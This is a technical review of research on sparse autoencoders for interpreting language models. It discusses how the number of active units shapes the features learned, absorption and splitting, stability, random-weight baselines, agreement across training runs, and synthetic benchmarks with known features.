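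Live units can also correct other units. Among the ten most active units in their GPT-2 Small autoencoders, Gao and colleagues often found pairs with almost exactly opposite dictionary vectors. The less active unit of each pair never seemed to have a meaning, and they suspect that it cancels the other unit's false activity. They did not say that these units had ever been dead, but training on the remaining error could easily produce such units, since one unit's false activity is part of the error that another can remove.

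Ayonrinde suspects that many revived units remain underused, so he wanted to help units before they died. Neither his count of dead units nor Gao and colleagues' distinguishes revived units from units that never died, so the counts cannot show whether revived units are worse. A low count is also not a reliable sign of quality, since in O'Neill and colleagues' comparison, the encoder with the most dead units also had the units that were easiest to describe.

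## Does the number of winners decide which features are found?

The value of $k$ chosen before training a TopK autoencoder affects which features it learns, as well as its reconstruction error. On the same MNIST images, Makhzani and Frey's units learned strokes when $k$ was large and whole digits when it was small. This could mean that $k$ only sets how finely the autoencoder divides its input. It could also mean that each input has a true number of features, and that an autoencoder with a different $k$ learns the wrong ones.

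### What a fixed k assumes

TopK assumes that every input contains the same number of features. With $k = 32$, a comma gets as many active units as the last word of a long argument.

Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, express such assumptions as probabilities. Minimising the reconstruction error plus a sparsity penalty is the same as finding the most probable codes under a prior distribution that the penalty defines. Autoencoders apply the penalty to each token separately and add up the results, so the prior for a text of $T$ tokens is a product:

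$$P(z_1, \dots, z_T) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(z_t)$$

The objective therefore treats the codes of neighbouring tokens as unrelated and assumes the same distribution of active-unit counts at every position. For TopK, this distribution is as narrow as possible, because a code with more than $k$ active units has probability zero. BatchTopK lets the count vary between tokens, but it applies the same cut-off to every token in the batch, so it includes no assumption that later tokens need more units than earlier ones.

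Lubana and colleagues found that later tokens in two language models probably need more features. Their estimate of the activity's intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of independent directions in which the activity varies, rose steadily with position in the text. It stayed nearly constant in artificial data whose statistics did not change over time. This evidence is indirect because they compared the same position across many texts, and greater variety between texts need not mean more features in any one token.

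They also prove that a small $k$ breaks up smooth structure. If the activity lies on a smooth surface with at least $k$ dimensions, an autoencoder with low error must use different active sets for some neighbouring points. For example, suppose the activity for the days of the week lies on a circle of radius one. With $k = 1$, each unit can cover only a short arc, and keeping the squared error below 1% everywhere takes 32 units. With $k = 2$, four units pointing up, down, left and right reconstruct every point exactly. The same circle therefore looks like 32 narrow features or four broad ones, depending on $k$.

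Gao and colleagues' limiting case of perfect reconstruction, with $k = 1$ and unlimited units, takes the first dictionary to its extreme.

### Different tests favour different values of k

Gao and colleagues varied $k$ in autoencoders trained on GPT-2 Small and found that no value was best on all their tests. In the 61 classification tasks, where the best single unit has to predict a property of the text, scores rose with $k$ and then fell. Short token patterns generally explained the units less well as $k$ grew.

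A third test measured how widely a unit affects the model's output. The researchers removed one unit's contribution and recorded the change in the score of every vocabulary token at 16 positions. For a list of changes $\delta$, they computed $(\|\delta\|_1 / \|\delta\|_2)^2$, which equals $m$ if $m$ entries change by the same amount and the rest don't change. By this count, removing a unit affected 10–14% of the entries, compared with 60% for removing one entry of the residual stream. The effects became more concentrated as $k$ rose. The researchers consider this a good sign because they hypothesize that natural features affect few outputs. The trend reversed at $k = 512$, close to the model's 768 dimensions, where many units are active on a large share of tokens.

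Changing $k$ after training is a separate problem. As described earlier, reconstruction gets substantially worse if users keep many more units than in training. With $k = 32$, the units ranked 33rd and below get no error signal from the reconstruction, so nothing trains their scores to be useful additions. Gao and colleagues' remedy, Multi-TopK, adds a second reconstruction with more winners to the loss:

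$$\mathcal{L}(k) + \tfrac{1}{8}\,\mathcal{L}(4k)$$

With $k = 32$, the network now also has to reconstruct the input from its top 128 units. This stopped the deterioration at every number of winners tested, but made reconstruction at $k$ itself slightly worse. Users can choose the number of active units after training, or replace the ranking with a fixed threshold. But the dictionary stays the same, so neither choice helps if training at the original $k$ produced the wrong features.

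### Splitting and absorption

Two ways features depend on sparsity are easiest to see with spelling. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied how the units of the Gemma Scope autoencoders represent the first letter of a token. They compared the units with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's activity with the correct letters as labels.

In one autoencoder, a unit responded to tokens starting with a lower-case "l" and another to tokens starting with a capital "L". This is feature splitting, where several units divide up what one unit could represent. It happened more often in sparser autoencoders. Chanin and colleagues don't consider it a serious problem, because both units are easy to identify and either description may be useful.

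Feature absorption is more misleading. Another autoencoder had a unit that seemed to detect tokens starting with "S", but it did not activate on the token "short", where a unit for that word was active instead. The "short" unit's dictionary vector pointed about a fifth as much in the probe's "starts with S" direction as the first unit's did, but the "short" unit was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount of that direction. Removing it strongly reduced the model's preference for the correct letter. When the researchers first took the "starts with S" direction out of its dictionary vector, removing the unit no longer had a significant effect. The "short" unit had therefore taken over the spelling information from the first unit.

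Sparsity favors merging two features into one unit whenever one feature implies the other. Let $p$ be the direction for "starts with S" and $c$ the direction for "short", both of length one and perpendicular. The token "short" contains $p + c$. Separate units for $p$ and $c$ reconstruct it with a total activity of 2. A single unit with the dictionary vector $(p + c)/\sqrt{2}$ also reconstructs it exactly, but with an activity of about 1.41, so the L1 penalty is lower. TopK has no such penalty, but the merged unit takes up one of the $k$ places instead of two, which frees a place for another unit that can reduce the error.

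Chanin and colleagues confirmed the cause in a test with four known features and an L1 penalty. When the features occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all four. When the second feature occurred only with the first, the second unit absorbed the first feature's direction, and the first unit did not activate when both features were present.

Every language-model autoencoder tested showed absorption, including a few TopK ones, and the rate was higher in wider and sparser autoencoders. No autoencoder's letter units matched the probe. When few units were active, the letter units tended to be usually right when active but to miss many tokens. Raising $k$ reduces absorption, but autoencoders with many active units tended to have letter units that gave more false alarms, although they missed fewer tokens.

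### When k is below or above the true number

Absorption needs a hierarchy among features, but Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, show that ordinary correlation between features is enough to make units mix them if $k$ is too small. They generated inputs from 50 perpendicular features in 100 dimensions, with an average of 11 present at a time, and trained BatchTopK autoencoders with different values of $k$. At $k = 11$ the autoencoder learned the true features exactly. At $k = 5$ every unit was a mixture. At $k = 18$ some units were mixtures, but many were correct.

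The way units mixed features depended on how those features were correlated. In a smaller test with five features, of which an average of two were present, the researchers started training from the correct dictionary and set $k$ to 1.8, a fractional value that BatchTopK allows. The units for four of the features each gained a component of the fifth, which was positive if the fifth tended to occur with the other four and negative if it tended not to. The researchers would therefore expect a language model's unit for French poetry to contain a meaningless negative amount of "Harry Potter".

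These mixtures give a lower reconstruction error than the true features. At $k = 5$, the trained autoencoder had a squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for one built from the true features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also prove that when $k$ is below the true number of active features, the correct dictionary is not a local minimum, so some small change to it will always lower the error.

For example, suppose two perpendicular features $a$ and $b$ sometimes occur together, but $k = 1$. If the winning unit's dictionary vector is $a$, the squared error on the input $a + b$ is 1. Tilting the vector about 6 degrees towards $b$ lowers this error to 0.80, and raises the error when $a$ occurs alone from 0 to only 0.01. The tilt therefore lowers the average error unless $a$ occurs alone at least about 20 times as often as it occurs with $b$. If the pair is rarer than that, a smaller tilt still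 lowers the average error.

Gao and colleagues, Bussmann and colleagues and many others compared selection rules partly by their reconstruction error at equal sparsity. This evidence is weaker if $k$ is too low, because the autoencoder with the lowest error may be the one that mixes its features most effectively.

Starting with $k$ too large did less harm than starting with it too small. The autoencoder still found the correct features when the researchers lowered $k$ from 20 to 11 during training, but many units' features stayed wrong when they raised it from 2 to 11. Makhzani and Frey had also lowered $k$ during training, but to prevent dead units.

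### Matryoshka autoencoders

A Matryoshka autoencoder, named after the nested Russian dolls, tries to prevent absorption without changing $k$. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes it as several nested autoencoders trained at once. The units have a fixed order, and for each of several sizes $m$, the first $m$ units have to reconstruct the input by themselves:

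$$\hat{x}^{(m)} = W_{1:m}\, z_{1:m} + b'$$

Training adds up the errors of the autoencoders of all sizes. The researcher either fixes these sizes in advance or draws them at random for each batch. Suppose the unit for "starts with S" comes early in the order and the unit for "short" comes late. The smaller autoencoders do not contain the late unit, so their errors on the token "short" would rise if the early unit did not activate.

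*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) compared the Matryoshka design with six others, using over 200 autoencoders and eight measures. With between 40 and 200 active units on Gemma 2 2B, the Matryoshka design did best on five of the eight. One of these was absorption. Another was how well removing a few units can correct a classifier for people's professions that has also learned to rely on gender. Larger dictionaries made absorption worse in every design, but only slightly in the Matryoshka design.

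Its reconstruction was worse than TopK's and BatchTopK's, especially with fewer than 100 active units. Given Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's result, this is not necessarily a fault. But with more than 200 active units, its advantage on the other measures often disappeared. It also had no advantage in the gender test on Pythia-160M, a much smaller language model. Karvonen and colleagues suspect that the smaller model represents the tested concepts less clearly.

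The synthetic test in *From Flat to Hierarchical* showed another drawback of the nested design, which gave related features a spurious negative overlap. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) adds that nesting does not guarantee the same features across training runs or sparsity levels. The researcher must also choose the nested sizes, and this choice influences which features count as general.

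### Units near the cut-off

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's results are a reason to raise $k$, but a larger $k$ can make the active set less stable. In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested whether units active for a sentence stay active when the sentence is paraphrased. They trained TopK autoencoders on GPT-2, with three random starts for each combination of three dictionary sizes and three values of $k$. The table shows how often rare units, those active on 0.5% to 5% of inputs, stayed active after paraphrasing.

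| Setting | Rare units that stayed active |
|---|---|
| $k$ = 32 / 64 / 128 | 64.5% / 59.1% / 49.7% |
| Units = 3,072 / 6,144 / 12,288 | 57.5% / 58.9% / 57.0% |

Raising $k$ from 32 to 128 lowered the score by 14.8 percentage points, though it also reduced reconstruction error. Dictionary size had little effect on the score.

Huang and colleagues attribute the loss to crowding at the cut-off. The last winner and the first loser had nearly equal scores for 10% of the inputs at $k = 32$ and for 54% at $k = 128$. A small change in wording can then reverse their order. One unit ranked 128th for the original sentence but 155th for a paraphrase. Among the active units nearest the cut-off, 94.1% dropped out after a paraphrase, compared with 0.6% of those farthest from it.

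Their repair adds a loss for pairs of paraphrases. If a unit is active for the first version, its score on the second has to exceed the scores of the units just below the cut-off by a set margin. On 1,712 pairs not used to design or tune the method, the survival rate of rare units rose from 46.7% to 55.5%, with almost no change in reconstruction. Widening the gap at the cut-off for all inputs roughly quadrupled the error in the tuning data and made rare units less stable. The repair helped slightly on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a model from Alibaba, but not on Gemma 2 9B, where the cut-off was less crowded.

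The size of the problem in normal use is uncertain. The paraphrase tests averaged the activity over each text's tokens into one vector, whereas the autoencoders had learned to reconstruct single tokens. An average over many tokens probably contains more features, each weaker, so averaging alone would put more of them near the cut-off. Some rare units may also correctly represent a particular wording, and these should become inactive when the wording changes.

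Stability is also an imperfect measure of quality. In the smallest autoencoder, the survival of rare units fell from 80% after 200,000 training tokens to 65% after 10 million. A unit that mixes several related features might survive paraphrases better than a correct one, because it has more ways to become active.

### Stable cues and constant signals

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, argue that sparsity also favours some kinds of feature over others. Text in which a model reasons step by step often contains words such as "wait", while the reasoning itself can take many forms. They represent the activity for such text as

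$$h = a\,v + b\,g,$$

where $v$ is the direction of the recurring cue and $g$ is a random part spread evenly over $n$ other directions, with an average squared length of 1. The dictionary is perfect, with one unit for each direction. Their theorem states that under an L1 penalty with weight $\lambda$, the codes for the varying part satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j=1}^{n} z_j^2\Big] \;\le\; b^2 \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\; \frac{e^{-u^2/2}}{u}, \qquad u = \frac{\lambda\sqrt{n}}{2b}.$$

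If $a = b = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.4$, the penalty removes activities below 0.2 and lowers the rest by 0.2, leaving the cue with an activity of 0.8. If the varying part covers 100 directions, its strength in each is typically 0.1, and the theorem limits what survives to about 5% of its total squared strength. With 25 directions, the limit is 48%. Ma and colleagues prove a similar result for TopK. With ten winners, for instance, TopK would always keep the cue but only nine of the 100 other directions, usually a different nine for each phrasing.

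In each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, they selected the 100 units whose activity differed most between reasoning and other text. They inserted a few of each unit's strongest words or short phrases into text without reasoning, which activated between 45% and 90% of the units, depending on the combination. For the remaining units, a language model wrote other counterexamples, including paraphrases of reasoning that no longer activated the unit. No unit passed all the tests.

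This is good evidence that many supposed reasoning units respond to wording, but weaker evidence that sparsity is the reason. The units were selected for separating two kinds of text, and a unit that responds to a word like "wait" does that well. The theorem also assumes that reasoning has no stable direction of its own. If it did, an autoencoder could keep that direction as easily as the cue.

A stable direction can also be something the model uses. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) studied units that are active on more than 10% of tokens. These units look like failures of a sparse method, and each one regularly takes a place that a rarer unit could have used. They removed the directions of these units from the activity of Gemma 2 2B and trained a new autoencoder on what was left, which learned far fewer often-active units. When they instead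 removed the directions of an equal number of other units, the new autoencoder learned often-active units again. So the training method alone was not producing them.

Most of the very active units came in pairs with nearly opposite dictionary vectors. Gao and colleagues had suspected that one unit in such a pair cancels the other's false activity, but Sun and colleagues suggest that the two units together represent a single line. Because unit activities cannot be negative, a quantity that can be positive or negative needs two units, just as the circle above needed one unit for left and another for right.

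The researchers linked several groups of these units to specific signals. Some tracked the distance from the start of a sentence, a paragraph or the whole text. Others affected how certain the model was about the next token. Removing the direction of one such unit changed this certainty considerably, and the effect shrank when they prevented the model from rescaling its activity in response. This is stronger evidence than a readable pattern of activity, because it shows that the direction affects the model's output.

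Another group of units had no fixed meaning and seemed to follow whatever the current text was about. The researchers pushed the model's activity towards one unit of a pair, let the model continue a text, and had a language model judge which unit's examples the continuation resembled. For the pairs with the clearest effects, the judge was undecided in 2–5% of cases when the examples came from the same text, but in 53–80% when they came from other texts.

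The role of some often-active units is still unclear. Removing some units in the group linked to the model's certainty barely changed that certainty, and Sun and colleagues speculate that these units track other signals. But the results show that a real signal can be present on a large share of tokens, and neither a small $k$ nor a preference for rarely active units allows for that.

### Is there a right k?

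The right number of winners, $k$, for synthetic data is the average number of features present in an input. For language models, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose estimating $k$ from the average absolute cosine similarity over all pairs of dictionary vectors. Units that mix in the same features have more similar vectors, and in the synthetic tests this average was lowest at the true $k$.

In autoencoders with 32,768 units, trained on Gemma 2 2B and Meta's Llama 3.2 1B, the overlap rose sharply when $k$ fell below about 200. Classifiers restricted to a few units also did best with $k$ near 200. Many public autoencoders have fewer than 100 active units, so the researchers conclude that most have too few. They recommend the measure mainly for ruling out values of $k$ that are clearly too low, because the overlap on Gemma stayed almost level over a wide range of higher values. The measure also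 relies on the true features being nearly perpendicular, as they were in the main synthetic tests. If related features overlap, the dictionary with the least overlap is not the correct one.

There may be no single right value of $k$ for a language model. At $k = 750$ on Gemma, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that some units seemed to become purer and others more mixed, as if $k$ were too low for the first group and too high for the second. JumpReLU, which gives each unit its own threshold, did better than BatchTopK when many units were active. In the synthetic test, it also settled near the true number by itself over a wide range of penalty weights. Karvonen and colleagues found that fewer active units often made units easier for people to interpret, while more active units reduced absorption. They suggest 50 to 150 active units as a compromise between their measures, fewer than Chanin and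 Garriga-Alonso estimate.

Some of the dependence on $k$ is harmless because it only changes the level of detail. One unit for the letter L and separate units for its two cases can both be accurate, and so can descriptions of a digit as strokes or as a whole shape. But a unit that people read as "starts with S" misclassifies the token "short", and a French poetry unit that subtracts "Harry Potter" misrepresents the model at any level of detail. Chanin and colleagues could detect the first error because they knew how every token is spelled. For most features of a language model, nobody has a comparable answer key, so similar errors could easily go unnoticed.

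## Do readable or useful features show that the real ones have been found?

Researchers have offered five kinds of evidence that an autoencoder has found real features:

- its code reconstructs the input
- its code helps a classifier
- people can describe what activates its units
- the same units appear when training starts again from different random weights
- its units match features that the data contain or that the studied network uses

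Only a match answers the question directly. In their survey, Lamsiyah and colleagues draw similar distinctions and point out that these outcomes can agree, but that their definitions don't guarantee it.

For a language model, a unit can also match a property of the text without matching anything the model uses. For example, a unit may detect that text is in French even if the model doesn't use that unit's direction to choose its next word.

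### Edges, random patches and random weights

In the image experiments, researchers often treated dictionary vectors that looked like edges or pen strokes as evidence that the method had worked. But many methods find edges in photographs, including Ng's autoencoder with a KL penalty and sparse coding. Even k-means, which isn't designed to split a patch into parts, finds them if the researcher first removes the correlations between neighbouring pixels. This agreement is good evidence that edges are a real regularity of photographs, but it also means that finding edges is poor evidence for any one method. Nor does finding them show whether the method activates the right units for a particular image.

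In *The Importance of Encoding Versus Training with Sparse Coding and Vector Quantization* (2011), Adam Coates and Andrew Ng separated learning a dictionary from computing codes with it, two steps that researchers usually change together. They compared classification scores for combinations of several versions of each step. One dictionary required no learning and consisted of patches chosen at random from the training images. With a good encoder, it gave nearly the same classification accuracy on CIFAR-10 as the learned dictionaries. The encoder could be as simple as $\max(0,\, w_j \cdot x - \alpha)$, with the same threshold $\alpha$ for every unit.

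The patches were chosen at random, but they came from real images, so this dictionary was not arbitrary. Each unit measured how closely the input resembled one stored example. A classifier can perform well using many such measurements, even though a randomly chosen patch would not count as a discovered feature.

Andrew Saxe and colleagues proved in *On Random Weights and Unsupervised Feature Learning* (2011) that in certain convolutional networks with pooling, a unit with a filter made of random numbers still responds most strongly to a wave pattern of a particular frequency, wherever the pattern appears. The network's structure is enough to make the unit selective. They also found that a surprising share of the accuracy of some leading methods came from the structure alone.

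These results weaken the case for the winner-take-all features of 2013 and 2015. Makhzani and Frey judged those features mainly by classification accuracy, and they gave the classifiers codes with far more active units than in training. The accuracy therefore depends on both the learned dictionary and an encoder different from the one used to learn it. None of the comparisons described earlier keeps the encoder and replaces the learned filters with random patches, so we can't tell from them how much of the accuracy came from competition.

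### Readable units in a network that has learned nothing

For language models, researchers usually test readability automatically, as O'Neill and colleagues did, by having a model predict a unit's activity from a written description. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested what scores units get when the network has learned nothing. They took Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and replaced the trained weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance. They then trained TopK autoencoders with $k = 32$ on both versions and sampled 100 units from each autoencoder. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B wrote the descriptions and used them to judge whether marked tokens had activated the unit.

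In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. Scores fell close to chance only in a control where each token got a new random vector every time it occurred. In smaller models, the random versions scored lower. Bricken and colleagues had also found a clear difference between trained and random versions of a one-layer model.

The readable units of a random network probably describe its input. Suppose the vector for each token is a sparse sum of features, $x = Dz$, plus noise. Multiplying it by a random matrix $R$ gives $Rx = (RD)z$, plus noise, which has the same coefficients but new dictionary vectors. Heap and colleagues found in small simulations that some of this structure survives a random layer with a non-linear step. Such a layer can even make the activity easier to describe sparsely. They do not know which of these two effects explains the result for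 language models.

Another measurement, of how widely each unit's activity was spread over different tokens, did distinguish the trained models from the random ones. In the trained models the spread grew from layer to layer, so units in later layers responded to more varied tokens. In the random models it tended to stay low, because most units responded to one token or a few. "Active on the word *however*" is an accurate description of such a unit and would score well, even though the network has learned nothing. Heap and colleagues argue that a high average score cannot rule out equally trivial units in trained models, though they do not claim that those units are equally trivial.

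### Autoencoders with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues left the language model intact and restricted the autoencoder instead. They trained autoencoders with 73,728 units on the activity of Gemma 2 2B and compared them with three restricted versions:

- **Frozen decoder:** the dictionary vectors keep their random starting values, and only the encoder learns.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** the dictionary vectors can move, but the cosine similarity between each vector and its starting value must stay at 0.8 or higher.
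- **Frozen encoder:** the encoder weights stay random, and the autoencoder learns only its thresholds and dictionary vectors.

The table shows results for BatchTopK autoencoders with an average of 160 active units. The probing columns give the accuracy of a classifier that sees only the best unit or the best five, where guessing would give 50%. The editing test replaces some of the unit activities for one word, such as "Paris", with those for another, such as "Tokyo". A good edit changes only the intended fact, so that the model places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language spoken there.

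| Version | Variance explained | Probing, one unit | Probing, five units | Editing score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 85.2% | 72.1% | 84.9% | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 78.5% | 65.9% | 72.3% | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 57.0% | 69.2% | 79.7% | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 47.5% | 63.8% | 73.1% | 0.641 |

In the readability test, descriptions predicted whether a unit was active with 90% accuracy for the fully trained version and 88% for the soft-frozen one. TopK autoencoders showed the same general pattern, although they had recovered nearly all the features in Korznikov and colleagues' easier synthetic test.

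The restricted versions do surprisingly well, but none matches full training on everything. The soft-frozen decoder comes close on readability and editing, and the frozen decoder comes closest on probing. In 30 comparisons on two language models, with three training runs each, full training was significantly better in all 30 for reconstruction, in 21 for probing with one unit, and in 20 for editing. With only three runs, a nonsignificant gap is weak evidence that two versions are equally good.

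The restricted versions are also not entirely random. The encoder still learns when the decoder is frozen, and it determines when a unit is active. Readability and probing depend only on when and how strongly a unit is active, so a good score with random dictionary vectors mainly shows that these tests don't measure those vectors. Freezing the encoder is a better test of random units, and only about 30% of the units in that version had descriptions that were right more than 70% of the time.

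The soft-frozen decoder also leaves considerable room for learning. A vector with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting value can have a similarity of 0.6 to some new direction. This is a strong resemblance, because unrelated directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of only about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that a given feature has practically no chance of having a similarity of at least 0.8 to any random starting vector, but this does not rule out partial matches. When they raised the minimum similarity to the starting value to 0.95, which leaves room for a similarity of about 0.31 to a new direction, the editing score fell from 0.728 to 0.681.

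The editing scores should be measured from a baseline above zero. Each score averages how well an edit changes the intended fact and how well it preserves the others, so an edit that does nothing still gets credit for preserving facts. One restricted autoencoder on the same layer explained essentially none of the variance and still scored 0.42. Measured from 0.42, the autoencoder with a frozen decoder gained less than half as much as the fully trained one. The test also learns which units to swap, so a good score can come from a group of units, none of which represents the fact alone.

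Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests rather than a verdict on SAEs, and the results support that reading. A readability score of 0.90 means little without the comparison to a heavily restricted autoencoder, which scores 0.88.

### Different starting weights, different units

If an autoencoder finds the features a network really has, another autoencoder trained on the same data should find them too. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two autoencoders, each with 32,768 units, on the activity of one layer of Pythia 160M. Both received the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and differed only in their random starting weights.

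The units of an autoencoder have no fixed order, so the researchers first paired them up. An algorithm found the one-to-one pairing with the highest average similarity, once for the encoder weights and once for the dictionary vectors. They counted a unit as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. By this standard, the two autoencoders shared 42% of their units. Two autoencoders with about 131,000 units, trained on Llama 3 8B, shared only 30%.

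This could be harmless, since the network may have far more features than the autoencoder has units, so that each run finds a different selection. But if every run drew its units at random from one large pool, a unit would have a 58% chance of being absent from any one other run, and only about a 1% chance of being absent from eight others ($0.58^8 \approx 0.013$). When Paulo and Belrose trained nine autoencoders, about 35% of units appeared in only one. Nearly every run seems to find a common core of units, and each seems to add many that hardly any other run finds. Those extra units may come from a very large set of rare features, or they may be by-products of the starting weights.

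A unit's readability does not show which of these two explanations is correct. One unit responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity with a score of 0.865. The most similar unit in the other autoencoder had a similarity of only 0.10 and responded to something else. Shared units had better descriptions on average, but many units found in only one run were also easy to describe.

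TopK autoencoders agreed less across runs than ReLU autoencoders with an L1 penalty, even at the same sparsity. Adding units or raising $k$ reduced the agreement, and longer training increased it. Greater agreement does not mean a method is more accurate, since two runs can make the same mistake. In Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's experiments, setting $k$ too small pulled autoencoders away from the true dictionary even when they started from it, and other runs with the same $k$ would face the same pressure.

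Autoencoders can also resemble each other because they started from the same random seed. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's researchers that every autoencoder in the Gemma Scope collection did, so the seed may explain some of the similarity that others have reported between autoencoders for neighbouring layers.

### Is "Einstein" one feature?

A unit that appears in every run might still combine several features. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested whether an SAE's units are complete (none are missing) and atomic (none splits into smaller parts).

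One study tested whether autoencoders find a complete set of features by moving units from larger autoencoders into smaller ones trained on the same layer of GPT-2 Small. If adding a unit lowers the reconstruction error, the unit supplies something the smaller autoencoder lacked. If the error rises, the smaller autoencoder already represented the same thing. Of the 1,536 units in one autoencoder, 657 had no close counterpart in another with 768 units, and adding such units tended to lower the error.

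One of the new units responded to the phrase "make sure". When it was active, the smaller autoencoder's error was 0.59 higher than usual, compared with 0.29 for the larger one. The smaller autoencoder had missed this phrase rather than merging it into a broader unit.

A larger autoencoder can combine features that a smaller one keeps separate, so adding units does not simply complete the list of features. Leask and colleagues give the example of three colours and three shapes. Six units, one for each colour and shape, can describe every coloured shape with two active at a time. With nine units, one for each combination, only one needs to be active. A sparse method with enough units will therefore learn a unit for "blue square" rather than separate units for "blue" and "square".

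To look for such combinations, they trained a second autoencoder, a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 dictionary vectors of a GPT-2 autoencoder. The meta-SAE had 2,304 units and used about four of them for each vector. It split the vector of a unit for Albert Einstein into parts for science, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. When given descriptions of a unit's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked that unit out of five candidates 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

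These decompositions show that the vectors share structure, but the meta-SAE has the same weakness as any other SAE: it returns a short sum for any vector. It also left about 45% of the variance unexplained. Its units resembled those of ordinary autoencoders of similar size, which is evidence that the parts are not arbitrary. However, both kinds of autoencoder are trained to produce sparse descriptions, so they could share the same errors.

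A vector's geometry does not show how the language model uses it. If later layers respond to the Einstein direction as a whole, then "Einstein" is a feature of the model, even if the direction looks like a sum of "scientist" and "German". Leask and colleagues are unsure whether a unique set of basic units exists, and advise researchers to choose an autoencoder's size to suit the task.

### Tests with an answer key

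Synthetic data avoid these ambiguities because the researcher knows the true features. In Korznikov and colleagues' experiment with common and rare features, TopK found 43% of the features. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka autoencoders explained the same share of the variance as TopK, about 71%, but found only 7–9% of the features. Autoencoders with the same reconstruction score therefore differed roughly fivefold in how many true features they found.

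The contrast was greater when all features were equally common. BatchTopK explained about 67% of the variance, a fairly good score, but only three of the 3,200 true features had a dictionary vector with a similarity above 0.8.

The experiment was harsher than it may appear because it had only 100 dimensions. It had 32 features per dimension, the same ratio as the units in the Gemma autoencoders, but the typical interference was nearly half the strength of one feature. With 160 active features in 2,304 dimensions, the interference would be about a quarter of that strength.

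In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built a test closer to the size of real models, with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions and 34 active at a time on average. Many features belong to hierarchies, in which a feature such as "golden retriever" can be active only if "dog" is, and some features tend to occur together. They gave the autoencoders only 4,096 units, because a language model presumably has more features than any autoencoder has units. They then compared the learned dictionary vectors with the true ones and measured how well each unit detected the feature it matched best.

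Matryoshka autoencoders did best on both measures, although their reconstruction was poor. Matching pursuit autoencoders reconstructed well but did not learn the true features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso explain that these autoencoders used accidental overlaps between features to reduce the reconstruction error. A stronger encoder can therefore make this error a worse guide to whether the true features have been found, even though it removes the limits of a one-pass encoder.

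No method recovered all the true features, which is worrying because the data satisfy the central assumption of SAEs, that every input is a sum of a few feature directions. The ranking of the methods is less certain. Korznikov and colleagues ran the same benchmark with their own training settings. TopK did best, with an average similarity of 0.64 between each true feature and the closest dictionary vector at $k = 20$, and Matryoshka did worst, with 0.31. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had left TopK out of their comparison, but their results had favoured Matryoshka.

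Even the scale of the input can change which features an autoencoder finds. The last step of a language model multiplies its activity by a matrix to get a score for each possible output, and this matrix may stretch some directions more than others. If it stretches one direction by 100 and leaves another unchanged, an error in the first direction adds 10,000 times as much to the squared error of the output scores as an equal error in the second. The stretching is reversible, so the stretched and unstretched activity contain the same information.

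In *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery*, Xiao and Wilson (2026) trained TopK autoencoders on both versions of synthetic data. The data was made from 16 features in eight dimensions, with two active at a time. The table shows the average similarity between learned and true features.

| Where the features form simple sparse sums | Trained on unstretched data | Trained on stretched data |
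|---|---|---|
| Before stretching | 0.84 | 0.50 |
| After stretching | 0.48 | 0.84 |

The autoencoder did well when the data was in the same form the researchers had used to create the features, and badly otherwise. On real language models, autoencoders trained on unstretched activity reconstructed that activity better in all 18 settings, and those trained on output scores reconstructed the scores better in 17. Neither result shows which version is closer to the model's own features, because nobody knows what form the model represents them in.

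### Detecting and steering known concepts

Researchers can test SAE units in practice without knowing a model's true features. If the units correspond to the model's concepts, they should make those concepts easier to detect, especially when there are few labelled examples. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) by comparing, on more than 100 datasets, classifiers trained on SAE codes with classifiers trained on the model's original activity. They also made the task harder by using few examples, unequal classes, wrong labels, or test data that differed from the training data.

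The SAE classifiers won on some individual datasets. But when the researchers chose the method with the best validation score for each dataset, adding SAE classifiers to the candidates did not consistently improve results. Other apparent advantages also shrank or disappeared against better baselines. For example, classifiers that combined SAE activity across a whole text lost much of their lead when the researchers combined the original activity in a comparable way.

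In 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported a similar failure. Its SAE classifiers did worse than simple linear ones at detecting harmful requests, and the team gave SAE research a lower priority as a result. These results count against SAEs as detectors, but they are weaker evidence about whether the units are real, because a classifier on the original activity can also use information that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. Even a successful SAE classifier would not show that the model uses the same unit.

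Steering means changing a model's activity to make its output more or less about some concept. *AxBench* (2025), by Wu and colleagues, found that SAEs were not competitive at steering or at detecting concepts. Asking for the concept in the prompt steered best. Lamsiyah and colleagues discuss a comparison in which researchers tried to make a model answer in a chosen language. Adding the average difference between languages to the model's activity scored 84.5, and doing the same with SAE units scored 42.3. But the two methods used different layers, which may explain part of the gap.

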